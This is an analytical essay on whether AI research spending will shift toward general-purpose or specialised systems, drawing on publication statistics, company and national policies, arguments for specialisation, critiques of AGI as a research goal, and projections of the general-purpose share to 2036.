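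Language researchers have also begun to publish more at general machine learning conferences. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active language researchers placed about 80% of their papers at specialist language conferences until 2020. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine learning conferences had risen from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Someone who used to improve a parser for German might now work on a training method that helps with German, chemistry and code, and would want readers from all of those fields.

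None of these shares measures how much research is on general-purpose systems. Many language-model papers are applied work, such as a study of chatbots in tax offices, and a new method for training image classifiers may turn out to be very general. Conference figures also exaggerate the change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also covers journals and other outlets, counts about 34,000 papers on generative AI among 258,000 AI papers in 2024, or 13%.

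Outside computer science, the turn has barely started. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only 1.5% of scientific papers used or adapted a foundation model in 2024, up from 0.06% in 2016. Vision models, which can count cells or classify satellite images, accounted for nearly half of that use in 2024. Biologists and chemists mostly chose models made for biology. Language models made up half of all foundation models built, but only 29% of scientists' use. Nearly three quarters of the models scientists used in 2024 had under a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

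Some of this gap exists because scientists typically use models that are at least three years old. But much of it probably comes from the kind of data scientists work with. A biologist with 50,000 microscope images needs a way to process them cheaply, and a chatbot's knowledge of unrelated subjects such as law doesn't help with that.

### Universities, companies and countries

Universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies wrote 11%, according to Stanford HAI. But companies released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities released one. Epoch AI's staff judge which models are notable, looking for advances, historical importance or many citations. Measures of the field therefore mostly describe universities if they are based on papers and companies if they are based on compute.

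Companies also publish less of their most important work than they used to. They contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. If the unpublished work is mainly on frontier models, publication counts understate the turn to general-purpose systems. University researchers can still publish on general models without the computing power to train them, for instance by testing the models' reasoning or adapting small ones.

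In China, national policy emphasises applications. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy of using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of over 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Yet several Chinese companies say AGI is their aim. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described it as the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's primary objective in February 2025. Alibaba released 11 notable models that year, one fewer than Google.

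The contrast with the United States is easy to overstate. American companies talk more about AGI and spend far more, and the country produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30. But the US government's AI Action Plan also calls for faster adoption, and promoting applications doesn't have to mean promoting narrow systems. A Chinese hospital that meets its adoption target by connecting a DeepSeek model to its records creates demand for a general-purpose system. China's AI Plus policy would reduce the share of resources going to general-purpose systems only if it funded separate models for each industry, and its emphasis on agents suggests it will not.

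### The case for specialised systems

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field is pursuing the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is one of its four authors. They hold that even people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary software beats him easily. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive the many tasks we are hopeless at.

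Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, or skill at every possible task. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems correct, but it matters little to a company that wants one model for accounting, programming and customer service, because that fraction includes all of those tasks.

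The same difficulty affects their use of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next one. Across all possible sequences of 0s and 1s that begin this way, the next digit is 0 as often as 1, so no rule does better than guessing. But if the digits record whether a factory machine was running each minute, predicting the same digit again works very well. The theorem gives problems with no pattern the same weight as all others, whereas the tasks people pay for share much structure, such as language, arithmetic, and cause and effect, which a general model can exploit.

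A better argument is that tasks compete for a model's limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many large models now send each request through only some of their parameters, which they consider an admission that specialisation works. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialised model, unless it develops such specialised parts. But this exception greatly weakens their case, because if one company trains one model with specialised parts, the money still goes to a general-purpose system.

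They also accept Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". They say future builders of a protein model may need to know less about proteins, but the model will still do better if it specializes in them. AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model support this claim where the data are measurements. The contest results in mathematics and programming mostly don't, since newer general models overtook the specialized models within a year or two.

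LeCun has a further objection to language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance e of being wrong, and one error ruins the answer, then:

chance that an answer of n pieces is right = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each piece of an answer, an answer of 100 pieces is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 pieces is almost never right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never fixes them. If the model notices and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time. The assumption that models never fix their errors looks badly wrong, because OpenAI's o3 learned to check its programs against simpler ones, and agents now finish many tasks that take people hours.

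Goldfeder and colleagues instead want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns. They favour systems that learn the structure of the world from unlabelled data and can therefore predict the results of an action before taking it. A laboratory that followed this advice would release specialised systems, but most of its research would go into a shared ability to learn almost anything. By most definitions that is general-purpose research, even if its supporters call it something else.

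Customer demand also supports the view that general-purpose systems will keep attracting money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for general models that write software and carry out long tasks. OpenAI forecast that its data center capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to at least 10 in 2027. On this basis, Epoch AI expects the two companies to take a larger share of the world's AI compute for the next few years. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn makes that forecast less certain, but its customers seem to have switched to other general models rather than specialized ones.

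### Many bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a different future in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. One might translate contracts, another design circuit boards and a third test the designs. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually do any task without containing an AGI, a single system that could do them all.

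Drexler's account fits how companies sell AI better than how they build it. A customer who uses an AI tool to review contracts sees a bounded service, but the tool is usually a general model with instructions, documents and limited permissions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) likewise says that developers often adapt general-purpose AI to particular fields. Adapting a model costs much less than building it, so most of the research money goes to building general models.

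General agents that build cheap narrow systems could move the field back towards Drexler's picture. But the developers of those agents would still need money for research, so inference could shift to narrow systems while research remained focused on general ones.

### Doubts about AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal and argue that people who use the term appear to agree when they don't. A company could meet either of two standards for AGI linked to OpenAI without meeting the other. OpenAI's public definition is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

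"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" calls the habit of putting off hard decisions because a flexible tool might do anything "generality debt". For example, a hospital that buys a general assistant may never decide exactly what the assistant should do, so nobody can test whether it works as intended. The paper also raises the concern that pursuing AGI favours huge training runs that only a few companies can afford, and that those companies then choose the direction of research for everyone. Its examples of past mistakes include the rush into expert systems and the decades in which the field neglected neural networks. It calls for researchers to pursue many specific goals and share compute more evenly.

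Researchers who support AGI as a goal answer that better definitions would solve most of these problems. Some have proposed levels of AGI, similar to those engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this might help but think the term has too much cultural baggage. They make a reasonable case that AGI is a bad research goal, but that is a weak reason to expect less spending on general systems. A bank doesn't need a view on AGI to buy a general model for writing software, and it would presumably keep buying the model even if every company stopped using the term.

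Many researchers also doubt that the present approach will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Fortune (2025) reports that over three quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The AAAI also found that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Most respondents were academics, who don't control the largest budgets.

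Executives partly agree. *'It's missing something'* (2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman called it a significant step towards AGI but said it was missing "many things quite important", including the ability to keep learning after release. The survey predates much of the progress from reinforcement learning, and "current approaches" have changed since. More important, spending on general systems can keep growing even if the majority is right. A model that never becomes AGI may still be the cheapest way to do thousands of tasks, and if scaling stops working, companies may put more money into finding another general method. The survey is better evidence against forecasts that AGI will arrive soon than against continued growth in spending, though a long delay could eventually discourage investors who paid for AGI in particular.

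### What could change the share by 2036

The share of AI research resources going to general-purpose systems changes only if those resources grow faster or slower than the resources for narrow systems. Nobody knows the current share, but suppose for illustration that it is 40% in 2026. If resources for general systems grow 10% faster each year than those for narrow systems, the ratio between the two rises from 0.67 to 1.73 in ten years, and the general share reaches 63%. If resources for narrow systems grow 10% faster instead, the general share falls to 20%. Both results hold whether total spending doubles or grows a hundredfold.

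The share would rise most if agents could work longer and more reliably, because each new kind of task they can do gives companies another reason to pay for the same model. Cheaper adaptation would help too, especially if models could keep learning from a customer's work, which Altman found they couldn't do. Companies that own large narrow businesses could also move more chips to general models, as Meta did in 2025. In science, the share would rise if language models could handle images and measurements well enough to replace the vision and biology models researchers now use.

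Strict rules on reliability would favor specialized systems, since a system that does one thing is much easier to test. Rapid growth in fields that depend on measurements, such as weather forecasting, drug design and factory control, would also favor them. If general models stopped improving for several years, specialized systems would have time to catch up, and their advantage would last long enough to repay the cost of building them.

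Some trends would change the frontier developers' share of compute without much changing the share used for general-purpose systems. OpenAI and Anthropic can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever, and they could lose customers to cheap models that anyone can download, but those models are also general-purpose. A bank that moved from Claude to DeepSeek would reduce Anthropic's share of compute without changing the balance between general and narrow systems.
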